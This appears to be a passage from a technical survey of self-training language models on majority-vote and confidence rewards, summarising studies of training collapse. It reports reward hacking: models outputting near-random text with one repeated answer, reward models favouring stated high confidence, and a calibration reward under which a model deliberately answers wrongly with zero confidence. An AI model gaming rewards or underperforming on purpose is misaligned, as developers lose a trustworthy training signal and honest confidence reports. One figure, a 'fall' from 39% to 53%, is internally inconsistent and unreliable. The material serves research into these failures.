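This equivalence holds for single updates but not for whole runs. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with rewards based on majority votes, and to 84.5% with rewards based on correct answers. The errors at successive steps also shared a small component, so they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. Twenty steps of 256 problems each may be too few to reveal a collapse.

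### Collapse in longer runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Its accuracy on unseen competition problems at first rose about as fast as it did in training with correct answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept raising it. The peak was about 75% of the final performance with correct answers.

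At the collapse, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the initial model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, with vote agreement as the proxy reward and accuracy as the gold reward.

The vote makes this behaviour optimal. In the 60/40 example, the average reward is about 0.6, while a policy that always gives the same answer earns 1. The vote also can't move such a policy to a different answer, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which all responses earn 1, just as it learns nothing when they all fail.

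In 2026, He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five confidence rewards and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Adjusting the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples mostly changed when the collapse came. With the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The reward's formula affected how the model failed. Rewarding the product of token probabilities made answers too short, because each extra token lowers the product. At 90% per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35%, and a 100-token answer has 0.003%. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance degraded most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

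In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), self-certainty did worse, leading to collapse in every setting. With majority voting, a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single response.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that agreement across rephrased versions of a question kept voting accuracy stable in three Qwen models, while ordinary majority voting declined sharply. Rephrasing makes it harder for a policy to earn reward by reacting to particular wording. It does not rule out the simplest exploit, which is to give the same answer to every question, because those answers also match across rephrasings.

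### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't require repeated sampling, but ordinary RLHF can distort the answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that models mostly gave themselves high confidence scores after PPO or DPO training, but used more of the scale before it. If most scores are high, a filter based on them would do little to separate good answers from bad ones.

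To find the cause, they attached random confidence scores to responses from RewardBench and gave the responses to ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO. When two copies of a response differed only in the score, ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy 97% of the time for good responses and 87% of the time for bad ones. It preferred the better response in 92% of pairs without confidence scores, but in only 41% when the better response had a low score and the worse one had a high score. A DPO-trained model showed the same bias, but more weakly.

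One of their remedies trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Another removes the confidence statement before scoring a response, which gives a reward r̂, and then uses

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 above average, full confidence adds 1 to its reward and zero confidence subtracts 1. For an answer 1 below average, the signs reverse. The first remedy lowered Llama-3 8B's calibration error on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. Neither remedy uses correct answers during PPO, so if the reward model overrates padded answers, the policy can still learn to be confident in them.

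Even rewards based on correct answers can go wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied rewards for both accuracy and honest confidence. One family pays 1 − k(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −kc² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability p does best to state c = p, which earns an average of

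p − k·p(1 − p).

At k = 2, an honest attempt earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half (−0.12 at p = 0.3, for example). The model then does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. At k = 1 the average is p², so trying is better whenever p is above zero. More generally, a reward that makes honest confidence optimal avoids this problem if, as confidence approaches zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

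Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaw. On one mathematics dataset, accuracy fell from 39% to 53%, depending on difficulty, when the reward ignored confidence, to almost zero with k = 2. On a reading task with some of the source texts missing, it fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On another mathematics dataset, accuracy barely changed. With k = 1, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original on all of these tasks.

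### Where self-training has held up

High initial accuracy helps most. Rahman and colleagues found that only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved when trained with majority voting. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model began to improve after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect.

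He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. The count ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on correct answers. The researchers recommend the count as a test that needs no labels, but measuring reward accuracy as they define it requires correct answers.

Voting also requires final answers that a program can compare. Prasad and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles whose solution is a whole table. Exact matches were rare, so they doubled the number of samples to 16 and required only two matching solutions in the first round. Accuracy still rose from 11.6% to 18.1%. Essays and open-ended advice have no final answer to match, so a developer would need a looser measure of agreement.

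Choosing which problems to train on can delay collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO problems with the highest vote shares under the initial model and trained on them for three passes, or about 1,090 steps. This was roughly twice as long as training on the full dataset took to collapse. Performance was comparable to training on the full dataset with correct answers.

Training on a very small dataset can also avoid collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Accuracy on other competition problems still improved when the model trained on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

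Another option is to label every problem using the initial model's votes and keep those labels fixed. A policy that always gives the same answer then gets a reward only on problems with that label. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the initial model gave much less of the correct update than fresh votes did, so the model may also learn more slowly.

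Having a few correct answers makes this kind of training safer. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and found that accuracy on them peaked at nearly the same step as on the other test sets, so the held-out problems were enough to tell when to stop training. Correct answers can also supply some of the training pairs. Prasad and colleagues combined pairs based on correct answers with vote-based pairs from new problems and reached 66.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% using correct answers alone.
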